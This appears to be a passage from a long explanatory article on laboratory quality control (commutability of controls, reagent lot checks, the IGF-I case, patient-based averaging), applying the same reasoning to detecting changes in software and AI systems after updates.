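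The usual procedure comes from a working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC), whose statistical method Nilsson, Budd and colleagues set out in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*:

1. Collect fresh samples from patients, covering as much of the range of concentrations as possible. Vierbaum and colleagues give 30 as the recommended minimum.
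2. Measure the patients' samples and the control with both methods.
3. Work out how far the second method differs from the first on the control, and how far it differs on average for patients at about the same concentration.
4. Subtract the patients' average difference from the control's difference.
5. Compare the answer with a limit fixed beforehand.

In symbols, *D* = *B*(control) − *B*(patients), where *B* is the difference between the two methods' results. The control doesn't need a *B* of zero. If the new method reads 9% higher on patients, it should also read about 9% higher on a good control.

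The table works through both errors with invented numbers and a limit of 3 percentage points either way.

| | Patients | Control | *D* | What a laboratory that trusts the control does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | +1% | +9% | +8 points | Looks for a fault, and may "correct" good results |
| Missed shift | +9% | 0% | −9 points | Carries on as before |

Both controls fail the test, since 8 and 9 are well outside the limit of 3. The earlier invented blood value has a mean of 40, a standard deviation of 6 and a cut-off of 48. With the missed shift, everyone with a true value above 48/1.09, or 44.0, tests positive. This raises the share of people who test positive from 9.1% to 25%.

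The false alarm does harm only if somebody acts on it. If the laboratory divides all its results by 1.09 to bring the control back to its expected value, patients' results go from 1% too high to 1.01/1.09 of their true values, or 7.3% too low. Only people with a true value above 51.8 then reach the cut-off, and the share of positives falls to 2.5%.

*D* is an estimate with an uncertainty *U*, so the verdict depends on the whole range from *D* − *U* to *D* + *U*. The control is commutable for that pair of methods if the range lies inside the limit, and not commutable if the range lies entirely outside it. A *D* of 2 points with a *U* of 2 gives a range from 0 to 4, which crosses the limit of 3, so the result is inconclusive.

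Narrowing that range takes many measurements. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* (2026) used simulations to choose 80 patients' samples, each measured three times, and 40 measurements of the control, for a total of 280 measurements per method. This design gave a roughly 80% chance of correctly classing a control as commutable, assuming the control deviated from patients' samples by 10% and the limit was a generous 20%.

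Nilsson and colleagues base the limit on the size of difference that would matter medically, but there is no agreed way to turn this into a number. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* (2026) allots 40–50% of the total error allowed to laboratories, which gives 1.5% for sodium. An older approach, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, bases the limit on the scatter among patient samples. As *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)* (2025) describes it, the analyst plots one method's results against the other's for all the patients and draws a band that should contain 95% of such samples. A control passes if it falls inside the band. The band is wide when the two methods disagree erratically from patient to patient, so a poor pair of methods makes the test easier to pass. Vierbaum and colleagues note that the two approaches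 can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

Samples of human origin are not always commutable either. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compares five portable glucose instruments with a large laboratory analyser. Commercial controls and serum pooled from people were non-commutable or inconclusive on all five portable instruments. Whole blood prepared by the researchers was commutable on three or four of the five at each of three concentrations.

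### The growth hormone standard

A reference material that isn't commutable can make methods disagree even when every manufacturer has followed the traceability chain correctly. Doctors measure human growth hormone to diagnose disorders of its secretion. Most of the tests were traceable to the same International Standard, 98/574, yet comparisons between laboratories kept showing large discrepancies.

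To find out why, *Gaps in the Traceability Chain of Human Growth Hormone Measurements* tested preparations of the standard that had been dissolved according to several protocols and added to four kinds of serum. Four laboratories measured these preparations and ordinary serum samples, using five methods between them. On the ordinary samples, the methods correlated well, with average discrepancies of no more than 20%. None of the preparations of the standard was commutable for all the comparisons between methods.

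Recovery, the share of the added hormone that a method detects, differed more than tenfold between protocols for dissolving the standard. The choice of serum made a difference of up to 17%.

Suppose methods A and B agree on patient samples, but a standard containing 10 units of hormone reads 8 on A and 10 on B. The maker of A follows the rules and recalibrates the instrument until the standard reads 10, which multiplies every result by 1.25. A now reads 25% higher than B on patient samples, though both makers can document an unbroken chain to the same standard. JCTLM's *Commutability of certified reference materials* (2018) summarises the IFCC group's other statistical approach, which tests for this problem by assessing how effective the material is as a calibrator.

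### One sample sent to many laboratories

External quality assessment (EQA) exposed the growth hormone discrepancies. An organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories at the same time, and each measures its portion and returns the result. *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, 2025) traces published surveys of this kind back to the late 1940s, when results for the same sample differed two- to fourfold between laboratories. EQA assesses past performance, so it complements the laboratory's own controls, which staff use to decide whether today's results are fit to release.

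The organiser compares each result with a target value, which can come from a reference method, a consensus of expert laboratories or a consensus of all participants. If the sample is commutable and the target comes from a reference method, a deviation shows a real bias. For example, comparisons using creatinine samples that had passed a commutability assessment showed that enzymatic methods were more accurate than the Jaffe method.

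If the sample may not be commutable, the organiser cannot tell whether a deviation comes from the method or from the sample. Vierbaum and colleagues say that the only fair comparison is then between laboratories that use the same method. But if 100 laboratories use one manufacturer's test and a new reagent lot raises all their results by 5%, the group's consensus also rises by 5%, and every laboratory still gets a good report.

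Testing every batch of EQA material for commutability would help, but Vierbaum and colleagues, who work in this field, consider this unmanageable. A producer of a certified reference material makes one large batch and can run one large study on it. An EQA organiser covers many substances, with many batches of each every year, and every study needs its own 30 or more patients. Some of these patients should have extreme values, which can mean taking extra blood from severely ill people, and that is ethically doubtful. The samples also need to be fresh, since freezing can alter proteins, so laboratories have to measure them with all the methods at once. Organisers can include only the leading methods, which leaves out tests developed by individual hospitals for their own use.

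The organiser also cannot safely assume that a batch will behave like the last one just because the recipe was the same. In 2022, one German scheme had to exclude the results for an oestradiol (a sex hormone) sample from its evaluation because they were unusually scattered.

Adding a few unprocessed samples to the normal rounds doesn't replace a full study, but it takes less work because the participating laboratories are already measuring samples. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* describes a May 2024 round with four such sera and two processed materials. For each manufacturer's method, the researchers compared the average bias on the two kinds of sample. A gap larger than the limit suggests that the processed material doesn't react as real samples do.

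### Typical inputs that miss a software change

Software tests serve as control samples too, but most of them use typical inputs, which often fail to show a change.

Python's function for adding numbers, for example, became more accurate in version 3.12. A test that adds 0.5 and 0.25 would miss the change, because the result is 0.75 in both the old and the new version. Adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in the old version and 1.0 in the new one. An accounting program that compares its totals with totals stored years ago may therefore report mismatches after the upgrade.

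In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when language models repair programs after an upgrade. They built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database SQLite. Each task has a small program that met a stated requirement on the old version. The upgrade affects the program in 66 tasks, 25 of them without raising an error. The other seven tasks are controls.

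In the main experiment, a repair was a combination of code fragments from a fixed list, so the researchers could run every possible repair on the real software. A hidden set of inputs determined whether a repair was right. A release check used only the visible inputs to pass or block the repair. The researchers varied which inputs were visible. "Typical" inputs were ordinary cases, and an "edge input" was one extra case that they wrote from the release note to exercise the documented change.

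When the check used only typical inputs, it released 41.0% of the wrong repairs, averaged over 52 affected tasks. Adding a single edge input cut this to 6.5%. The check wrongly blocked 1% of the correct repairs in both cases. On 15 groups of tasks that the researchers built after first seeing the effect, the share of wrong repairs released fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

The same experiment also tested the old programs without repairs, which is closer to the problem of silent change. All 52 were broken after the upgrade, but the typical inputs exposed the fault in only 34. The other 18 would have appeared to work, like the analyser whose patient results shifted by 9% while its control stayed at 0%. The edge inputs exposed the fault in all 52, but this was guaranteed, because the researchers accepted only edge inputs that did so.

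Chen and colleagues had also written both the edge inputs and the hidden inputs from the same release notes, so the two sets might have been too alike. To check, they had GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap commercial model from OpenAI, write up to three inputs per task. They gave this "blind writer" the requirement, the release note and a typical input with its old output, but not the program, the possible repairs or the hidden inputs. They got the expected answers by running the old program on the old software.

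The blind writer's inputs exposed 50 of the 52 broken programs and cut the share of wrong repairs released to 0.070. Three of its inputs happened to match hidden ones, and without those three the share is 0.090. The result is nearly as good as the researchers' own, with no increase in correct repairs blocked.

The researchers also asked the writer to mark any input for which the old output was no longer the required one, and tried to improve the check by leaving those inputs out. This version performed worse, releasing 15.7% of the wrong repairs, because the writer had often marked the inputs that revealed the change.

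These percentages depend on the menu of fragments. When the researchers enlarged it from 405 to 1,491 fragments, the share of wrong repairs that passed on typical inputs fell to 0.278, because many of the added fragments were obviously wrong. They then added 233 harder distractors, fragments chosen because they gave the old output on the typical inputs. In a separate experiment, they let models write whole programs. The table gives the share of wrong repairs that passed.

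| Wrong repairs | Typical inputs | With one edge input |
|---|---|---|
| Original menu | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| Larger menu | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Larger menu with hard distractors | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Programs with hard distractors only | 99.0% | 16.8% |
| Whole programs by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Whole programs by qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Whole programs by GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

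The 16.8% is an average over tasks. Across all tasks combined, 31 of the 297 hard wrong programs (10.4%) passed the edge input, and all 31 were in seven tasks. An edge input tests one point in the region where behaviour has changed, and these programs were wrong elsewhere in that region, some because a limit was slightly off. The blind writer's inputs missed 24 of the 297, and only 10 programs passed both kinds of input. Several inputs spread over the changed region are therefore better than one, and some should lie just either side of any documented limit.

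The edge input worked least well on GPT-5.6-luna's whole programs, where nearly half of the wrong ones still passed. That share is rough because there were only 23 wrong programs, from nine groups of tasks. The model seldom wrote a wrong program, but its mistakes were harder to catch. Chen and colleagues did not test a more expensive model as a repairer, and a single edge input may give too much reassurance with stronger models.

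The study also found false alarms. Test inputs written by a smaller model, qwen3.6-35b-a3b, blocked 8.3% of correct repairs, compared with 1.0% for typical inputs. Most of these false alarms came from two tasks. In one, the old output depended on a module that the new Python no longer has, so no correct repair could reproduce it. In the other, the inputs were delays of 49 and 51 milliseconds around a 50-millisecond deadline, and the outcome varied from run to run. Running each test input several times on unchanged software would catch the second problem.

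The researchers also wrote their own definitions of a correct result. An AI audit flagged 34 of the 73, most often because a check seemed stricter than the stated requirement. Three human reviewers, one of them the first author, examined a sample of 40 for strictness and upheld none of the audit's 11 objections in that sample. Leaving out the checks that drew most of the objections did not change any verdict.

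All of this depends on a release note, and an unannounced change has none. Whoever writes the test inputs then has to guess what might change. The units, defaults and field meanings in the dependency record are a good place to start. If real requests leave a setting to the supplier's default, some test requests should leave it out too. In the warfarin example, by contrast, the hospital always asks the drug tool for all levels of severity. A test query that omitted this setting would react to a new default even though no patient's result had changed.

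### Scenarios for a lung cancer model

Laboratories have begun to apply their own kind of quality control to predictive models. One such model, mSTOP, uses machine learning to identify patients with non-small cell lung cancer who are unlikely to respond to immunotherapy, early enough to change their treatment. In June 2026, Huub van Rossum and colleagues proposed a control system for mSTOP, called "scenario-based multi-parametric QC", in *Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine*.

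According to a summary by Omnicuris, an education site for doctors, the system uses predefined scenarios drawn from the studies that originally validated the model. It automatically compares current input and output values with the benchmarks for those scenarios. Because it tracks several values at once, it should detect subtle shifts that a check on a single value would miss. It covers both the algorithm and the hospital's computer infrastructure, so it could in principle catch a fault in the connection between the laboratory system and the model. The summary gives no detection rates.

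Scenarios taken from validation studies have a clear advantage over invented ones because their values come from the kind of patient the model was built for, but they aren't necessarily commutable. *External validation of a serum tumor marker algorithm* describes STOP, a similar model for the same disease, which works from three tumour markers in the blood. Suppose a new reagent lot raises one of these markers by 9%. A scenario made of stored marker values never passes through the analyser, so the model receives the same numbers as last month and returns the same answer, even though real patients' predictions may have shifted. To cover the reagent, the laboratory would have to measure a commutable physical sample and run the model on the result.

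### Checking that test inputs shift with real cases

The same reasoning applies to any AI system. A stored image enters the chain after the scanner, so it can reveal a change in the processing or the model but not in the scanner. In the breast-screening case, mammograms saved before the X-ray software update would have produced the same recalls after it. A phantom, an artificial object that technicians scan in place of a patient, does go through the scanner. But it may be non-commutable if the new software sharpens the edges of real tissue and leaves a smooth block of plastic unchanged.

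The comparison itself carries over from the laboratory. After a known change, a team can run real cases and test inputs through both the old and new versions and check whether the results shift in the same way. The calculation of *D* stays the same for numerical scores, but for answers in categories, the share of answers that change can replace the average difference.

Suppose company B, which runs the drug-interaction tool, announces a new database and lets the hospital use both versions for a week. The hospital resends 500 real queries from its records, and the answers to 60 of them, or 12%, change. It also sends its 40 test queries, and none of the answers change. If the test queries were like the real ones, the chance of seeing no change would be 0.88⁴⁰, or 0.6%. Perhaps the pharmacists had chosen well-known interactions, on which every database agrees, while the new database differs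 on less common drugs. The hospital should replace some of the test queries with real ones.

Even a perfectly representative set of 40 queries would be too small to detect rarer changes reliably. If 1% of real answers change, 40 queries will show no change 67% of the time. About 300 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the chain includes a language model, the hospital should also send the queries to the old version twice to learn how many answers differ when nothing has changed. This problem is worse with fixed prompts for remote models.

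The comparison with laboratories fits less well here. A change of reagent often moves many patients' results by a similar amount, so an average describes it reasonably well. A software change may leave almost every case untouched but greatly alter the few that meet some condition, such as a total that involves a rounding error. The average difference is then close to zero for both real cases and test inputs, and the test inputs would pass a commutability test even if they included no affected cases. For software, it is therefore worth checking which real cases changed and adding some of that kind to the test set.

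A good result also holds only for the change the hospital examined, just as a laboratory control is commutable only for particular pairs of methods. Test queries that responded to a new database may not respond when the supplier changes the model that reads it. Vierbaum and colleagues complain that producers increasingly declare controls commutable without naming the methods or the criterion they used. The hospital's record for the drug tool should state which change the 40 queries were last checked against, how many real queries changed at the time, and what limit the hospital had set.

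## Testing a known change before accepting it

A laboratory usually knows when it is about to open a new reagent lot, so it can test the lot before any patient's result depends on it. Staff measure the same patient samples with the old lot and the new one and compare the results. Using the same samples removes differences between patients from the comparison, which are often far larger than the difference between lots.

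### How a laboratory decides on a new lot

The current guidance from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) is EP26, or *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* by Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues (2022). It separates a setup stage, which a laboratory goes through once for each test, from a quick evaluation of every new lot. With the flow chart in CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide*, the procedure runs as follows:

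1. Choose the concentrations to test, including some near a decision threshold.
2. Set the critical difference, the change between lots that would be large enough to matter medically.
3. From the critical difference and the test's normal scatter, find the number of samples and a rejection limit.
4. Measure the samples with both lots and average the differences at each concentration.
5. If the average is below the rejection limit, accept the lot. If the control samples have shifted although the patients' samples agree, give the controls new expected values.
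6. If the average reaches the limit, investigate.

The laboratory should set the critical difference before it sees any results, so that nobody widens it because the old lot is running out. Füzéry, in *Managing Reagent Lot to Lot Variability*, explains that setting it is fairly easy for a test with a single use, such as measuring the hormone BNP to diagnose heart failure. It is harder for hCG, the pregnancy hormone, which doctors measure for several purposes.

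A hospital can work out the critical difference from a clinical effect. For the invented blood value, 9.1% of people test positive at the cut-off of 48. If the hospital could cope with at most 12% testing positive, results near the cut-off can rise by only about 1 unit, so the critical difference is 2%.

The rejection limit has to be lower than the critical difference, because a new lot that reads too high by exactly the critical difference will have a measured average below that value about half the time. Johansen and colleagues work through a test whose critical difference is three times the standard deviation of its scatter. If that standard deviation is 2%, the critical difference is 6%, and three samples are enough with a rejection limit of 0.6 × 6%, or 3.6%. Both lots contribute scatter, so the average of the three differences has a standard deviation of 2% × √(2/3) = 1.6%. A lot that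 reads 6% high has a 92.9% chance of being rejected, and an unshifted lot has about a 3% chance.

This assumes that every measurement scatters independently. If an analyser reads slightly high for a whole morning, all the samples in that run share the error, and adding samples doesn't average it out. For a critical difference of 1.5 times the scatter, the EP26 tables give 10 samples for a power (the chance of detecting the shift) of 91%. If a small part of the scatter is common to the run, so that the independent part has 95% of the total standard deviation, a power of 90% requires 114 samples.

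*Sample size and rejection limits for detecting reagent lot variability* applied the older edition of EP26 to 83 chemistry tests in three laboratories. For more than half of the tests, one patient sample at each decision threshold was enough to check a new lot. Some others needed an impractical number of samples, and the number depended on how the researchers had defined the critical difference. EP26 does not cover clotting tests such as the one used to calculate the INR, because laboratories expect those to shift with every lot and correct for it.

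### The IGF-I case

In the best-known failure of this procedure, doctors noticed the problem before the laboratory did. IGF-I (insulin-like growth factor 1) is a protein the body makes in response to growth hormone, so a high level can be a sign of too much of the hormone. Füzéry recounts that doctors contacted a laboratory more and more often over two to three years about IGF-I results that looked falsely high. In many cases, experienced clinicians reported that the patient had no signs or symptoms of growth hormone excess.

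The laboratory belonged to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Its staff and colleagues at the University of Virginia, who used the same commercial test, reviewed five years of lot comparisons. Algeciras-Schimnich, Bruns and colleagues published the findings in 2013 as *Failure of Current Laboratory Protocols to Detect Lot-to-Lot Reagent Differences*. Every new lot had passed its comparison with the previous one. Yet across more than 100,000 patient results, the medians had shifted from lot to lot, and the share of high results had nearly doubled, to 17%.

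The share of low results had fallen as the share of high results rose, so the whole distribution had moved upwards, and the patients' symptoms did not match their results. This made a change in the patients a less likely explanation. Algeciras-Schimnich told Blum, in *The Path to Better Growth Hormone Measurement*, that inconsistent reagent lots caused the shift. The Mayo Clinic later replaced the commercial test with its own mass spectrometry test.

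Westgard (2013), in *Could your laboratory catch this error?*, reports the clinic's estimate that the shift caused perhaps 50 false positives for every 1,000 patients tested in a month. These led to further tests and anxiety. Bennett (2013), in *Twenty-Eight Grams of Prevention Is Worth a Half Kilogram of Cure*, considers the failure to detect the shift worse than the shift itself, because a laboratory that knew of it could have warned the doctors.

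The checks had missed the shifts because they used too few samples. Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues calculated that detecting the shifts with 90% power would have required more than 100 samples per comparison. Laboratories typically use 5 to 20, according to Füzéry.

### How many samples it takes to see a shift

The number of samples needed depends on how much the difference between new and old results varies from sample to sample. These differences scatter around the true shift with a standard deviation SD, so the average of *n* of them has a standard error of SD/√*n*.

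If the lot hasn't shifted, the average will lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time. A laboratory that raises the alarm outside this range therefore accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. If the lot has shifted upwards, the averages scatter around the shift instead of zero, and 90% of them lie above a point 1.28 standard errors below it. For a 90% chance of an alarm, this point has to coincide with the alarm limit:

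shift − 1.28 × SD/√*n* = 1.96 × SD/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × SD² / shift²

The alarm limit lies at 1.96/3.24, or 0.6, of the shift, which matches the factor of 0.6 in the EP26 example. If the paired differences have an SD of 10%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Samples | Smallest shift with a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 20 | 7.2% |
| 117 | 3% |
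| 262 | 2% |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many samples, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. Detecting a shift at the 2% limit for the invented blood value would therefore take 262 patient samples for every new lot. A test with 20 samples would have only a 27% chance of detecting a 3% shift.

### How small shifts add up

A lot that reads 3% too high therefore passes a 20-sample check 73% of the time. If five lots in a row each read 3% higher than the one before, the chance that all five pass is about 21%, and results would then be 16% higher than at the start (1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16). In the invented example, one such lot raises the share of people who test positive from 9.1% to 13.6%, and five raise it to 41%.

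Shifts in random directions would partly cancel. Five random shifts of 3% typically add up to 3% × √5, or 6.7%, still more than twice the size of one shift.

Larger samples alone don't solve this problem, because each check compares the new lot only with its predecessor. If the critical difference is 6%, even a perfect check should let a 3% shift through. EP26 has a subchapter on the problems of using lot checks to monitor long-term trends.

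A laboratory can detect a series of small shifts more reliably, without taking more measurements, by adding up the differences from successive checks. With 20 samples per check, the average difference from one check has a standard error of 2.2%, and the sum of five has a standard error of 2.2% × √5, or about 5%. The five shifts of 3% add up to 15%, about three times the standard error, so the sum has about an 85% chance of crossing the 1.96 limit. Füzéry also recommends watching the moving average of patients' results.

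When control results for BNP once shifted at Füzéry's own laboratory, staff measured five patient samples with both the old and new lots. The differences were striking, at the edge of what the laboratory allowed. The new lot would not have changed most patients' treatment, but the laboratory asked the manufacturer for a different one because staff worried that such differences would accumulate into long-term drift.

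Medical software can deteriorate through a series of approved updates, a problem that statisticians call "bio-creep". In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly under approval rules that set no limit on the rate of wrong approvals over time. Two rules that set such a limit controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods of this kind guarantee the limit only if the data distribution stays the same.

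### The procedure for an AI system

A team that learns of a coming change to a sensor, a tool or a remote model can follow much the same steps. Unlike the laboratory, which uses up blood with every comparison, the team can replay thousands of stored inputs and pay only for the computing.

1. Write down in advance how far the average score may move, how many decisions may change, and which changes are unacceptable even once.
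2. Replay stored inputs through the old version twice, to measure its ordinary variation.
3. Replay them through the new version, with everything else held fixed.
4. Run both versions in parallel on live cases. The old version continues to make the decisions, and the team only records what the new one would have done.
5. Accept or refuse the change. After accepting it, keep the old version available.

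Unlike a replay of stored inputs, a parallel run can test a new sensor. It also uses this month's cases, which may not resemble last year's. In a parallel run of an agent that books appointments, each patient gets two appointments if both copies can reach the booking system, so the new copy's requests should go to a recorder or a test account instead.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, provider, prompt or document retrieval method changes, or the documents undergo a major update. The set includes core tasks and previous failures. Because a language model can word the same answer in many ways, the tests check for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a leak of private data, rather than requiring identical text.

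The rules should cover format too, since another program often reads the output. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions stayed stable across models, while tasks that asked for data in a fixed structure went wrong more often. Some models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code, and one wrote JavaScript when the task required Python. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause, though ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure.

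### Decisions near the threshold

The average score can stay the same even when many decisions change. Suppose a team tests a new component by replaying 1,000 stored cases through a system that recalls every patient with a score of 0.50 or more. With the new component, 50 scores rise from 0.48 to 0.52, 200 fall from 0.10 to 0.09, and the rest stay the same. The system now recalls 50 more patients, but the average doesn't change because the rises add up to 50 × 0.04 = 2 and the falls to 200 × 0.01 = 2.

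The team should therefore count the decisions that change in each direction. The sample-size formula still works if each case counts as +1 when the decision changes from no to yes, −1 when it changes from yes to no, and 0 otherwise. If 15% of decisions change, the standard deviation of these values is about √0.15, or 0.39. For a 90% chance of detecting a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of positives, the team needs 10.5 × 0.15/0.03², or 1,750 cases. That is a modest number of stored inputs, though few laboratories could spare that many blood samples.

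In the warfarin example, the new drug-interaction database changed the answers to 60 of 500 real queries. Suppose doctors see a warning at severity level 3 or above. Of the 60 changes, 35 might have no effect on whether a warning appears, while 15 add a warning and 10 remove one. The hospital could have decided beforehand to refuse the new database if it removed even one warning that its pharmacists consider necessary. To apply that rule, the pharmacists need to check only the 10 answers that lost a warning, plus the 15 that gained one if they also want to know whether the new warnings are useful.

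### An evaluator changes its software

When METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, replaced its testing software, it ran the same tasks on both the old system and the new one. The software, which gives the model its instructions and carries out its requests, is an upstream component. METR summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. It compared five models on its existing set of tasks:

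| Model | Old software (minutes) | New software (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

These changes average only −4% because the rises and falls nearly cancel. METR therefore also compared each model's scores task by task, much as a laboratory compares paired samples. GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better on the old software. If the switch had made no difference, two or more such results among five models would occur only about 2% of the time. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to how the old software prompted them. The change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was larger but not significant, and its time horizon on the old software was already very uncertain, with a range of 56 to 247 minutes.

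METR was also enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228 at the time, and its published estimate for o3 rose from 94 to 121 minutes. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. The estimate for o3 was 116 minutes on the old software and 119 on the new, so the rise came from the new tasks rather than the new software.

The exercise also shows why old versions are worth keeping. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. METR had used the old software to run the new tasks on two models shortly before their provider retired them.

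### A better model that makes new mistakes

A new version can be better on average and still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied language models that grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the prompts fixed, replaced the models with newer versions from the same family, and compared the models' grades with human grades.

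Replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5 raised agreement with the human grades from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another, but 5.7% of cases went from right to wrong. Some of these reversals may be random. Yu and colleagues repeated their runs for a related series of Gemini models and found the averages very stable, but individual answers could still change from run to run and cancel out in the average.

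The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. When the researchers moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a prompt that asks for a grade directly. On the same data, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that has the model grade the passage against a list of questions. A new model that its supplier announces as better may therefore not be better for a particular customer.

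Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong after a model is updated. In one of their examples, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Negative flips were common in the small open models they studied. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and the updated models failed 17 to 40 of those.

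Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which cases would flip, so that a system could send the risky ones back to the old model. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal worked best for every update. The method needs access to the inner workings of both models, which most commercial providers don't offer, and the old model must still be running.

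### Whether every change is worth a check

According to Füzéry, a full comparison for every test and every new lot is very time-consuming and too expensive for many laboratories. Westgard says the IGF-I case would have required more samples than even large laboratories could practically test.

One reply is to match the effort to the risk. Füzéry describes a scheme that Martindale and colleagues published in 2006, which sorts tests into three groups:

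- For tests that have shown large differences between lots before, such as hCG, the laboratory compares 10 patient samples every time.
- For tests that rarely differ between lots, it measures patient samples only if the controls misbehave at first or show a persistent shift within 48 hours of the change.
- For tests that are very laborious, or that leave little sample over, it relies on four measurements of each control.

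This scheme saves a lot of work, but it relies on a test's past record, and weak checks make that record look better than it should. The IGF-I test's own lot comparisons found no problem for five years, so a laboratory using this scheme might have reduced the checks on it. The scheme also works only if the controls are commutable.

It would be safer to base the amount of testing on the harm a missed change could do. A tool that suggests titles for documents may need only an automatic replay. A tool that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations deserves a parallel run and a pharmacist's review, however well earlier updates went. For AI systems, the replay is often quick, and most of the work is having people examine the decisions that changed. Long agent tasks are an exception, since each run can take hours of computing.

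Bennett suggests that laboratories pool their results, with each testing about as many samples as it does now. Six laboratories with 20 samples each would have 120, enough to detect a 3% shift in a lot that they all receive. Bennett also urges laboratories to publish their failed checks, as aviation does with accidents, and to return bad lots, because returns cost the manufacturer money. Customers of the same remote tool could also pool their replays if they use it for similar requests.

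## Detecting unannounced changes from the stream of real cases

A lot comparison or a replay works only if somebody knows a change is coming. Nobody gets notice when a reagent deteriorates in an open bottle or a supplier alters a database overnight. To catch such changes, laboratories repeatedly measure control samples and monitor patients' results.

### Daily control samples

A laboratory typically measures a control at least once a day and plots the result on a chart. One line marks the expected value, and others mark two and three standard deviations (SD) above and below it. The chart is named after Stanley Levey and Elmer Jennings. According to MLO's *The most purely patient-based quality control*, they originally plotted duplicate measurements of patients' samples because commercial controls did not yet exist.

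The most common way to judge the chart is by the Westgard rules, which *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* describes as 50 years old. The main ones are:

- One result beyond 2 SD is a warning. Chance alone produces one in about every 22 measurements.
- One result beyond 3 SD is an alarm. Chance produces one in about 370.
- Two results in a row beyond 2 SD on the same side suggest a bias.
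- One result more than 2 SD high and another more than 2 SD low suggest that the random scatter has grown.
- Ten results in a row on the same side of the expected value suggest a small bias.

In the earlier example, the invented blood value has a mean of 40 among patients and an SD of 6 between them, and a new reagent lot adds 2. Suppose repeated measurements of a commutable control have an SD of 1. After the change, each control result has a 16% chance of lying beyond 3 SD and a 50% chance of lying beyond 2 SD. If the laboratory measures one control a day and raises an alarm after one result beyond 3 SD or two in a row beyond 2 SD, the alarm comes after about four days on average. At 300 patients a day, about 1,200 results are wrong by then.

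A control also shows only how the analyser behaved when it was checked. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, point out that this method assumes an error lasts until the next control, which isn't always true. A fault that starts at ten and clears by noon never appears on a chart of morning controls. When a control fails, the laboratory may have to repeat every analysis since the last control that passed.

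### Averaging patients' results

Patients' samples pass through the analyser all day and cost nothing extra. They have no commutability problem, since they are the real samples that a control imitates. Laboratories can learn little about the analyser from one patient's result, but the average of a hundred results should stay roughly the same from day to day.

Robert Hoffmann and M. E. Waid proposed using this in 1965 under the name "average of normals". Dong, Meng and colleagues, in *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC*, trace today's patient-based quality control back to that paper. A modern version works as follows:

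1. Take a period when the test was stable, and calculate the mean and SD of the patients' results.
2. Remove extreme values, because a few very sick patients can move an average a long way.
3. Average the last *N* results.
4. Raise an alarm if the average leaves the limits, which often lie three standard errors from the mean.

*Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* applied this to a test for the antibiotic gentamicin, where the laboratory's routine checks had missed real shifts. The researchers used the first six months of 2015 as the stable period. They counted any result too low to measure as 0.2, dropped results above 5.0 milligrams per litre (4.4% of the data), and averaged the rest in blocks of 100.

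Many laboratories use an exponentially weighted average instead, in which older results gradually lose influence:

new average = *λ* × latest result + (1 − *λ*) × old average

A smaller *λ* gives older results more weight. With *λ* = 0.02, the average varies about as much as a plain average of 99 results, and with *λ* = 0.05, about as much as a plain average of 39.

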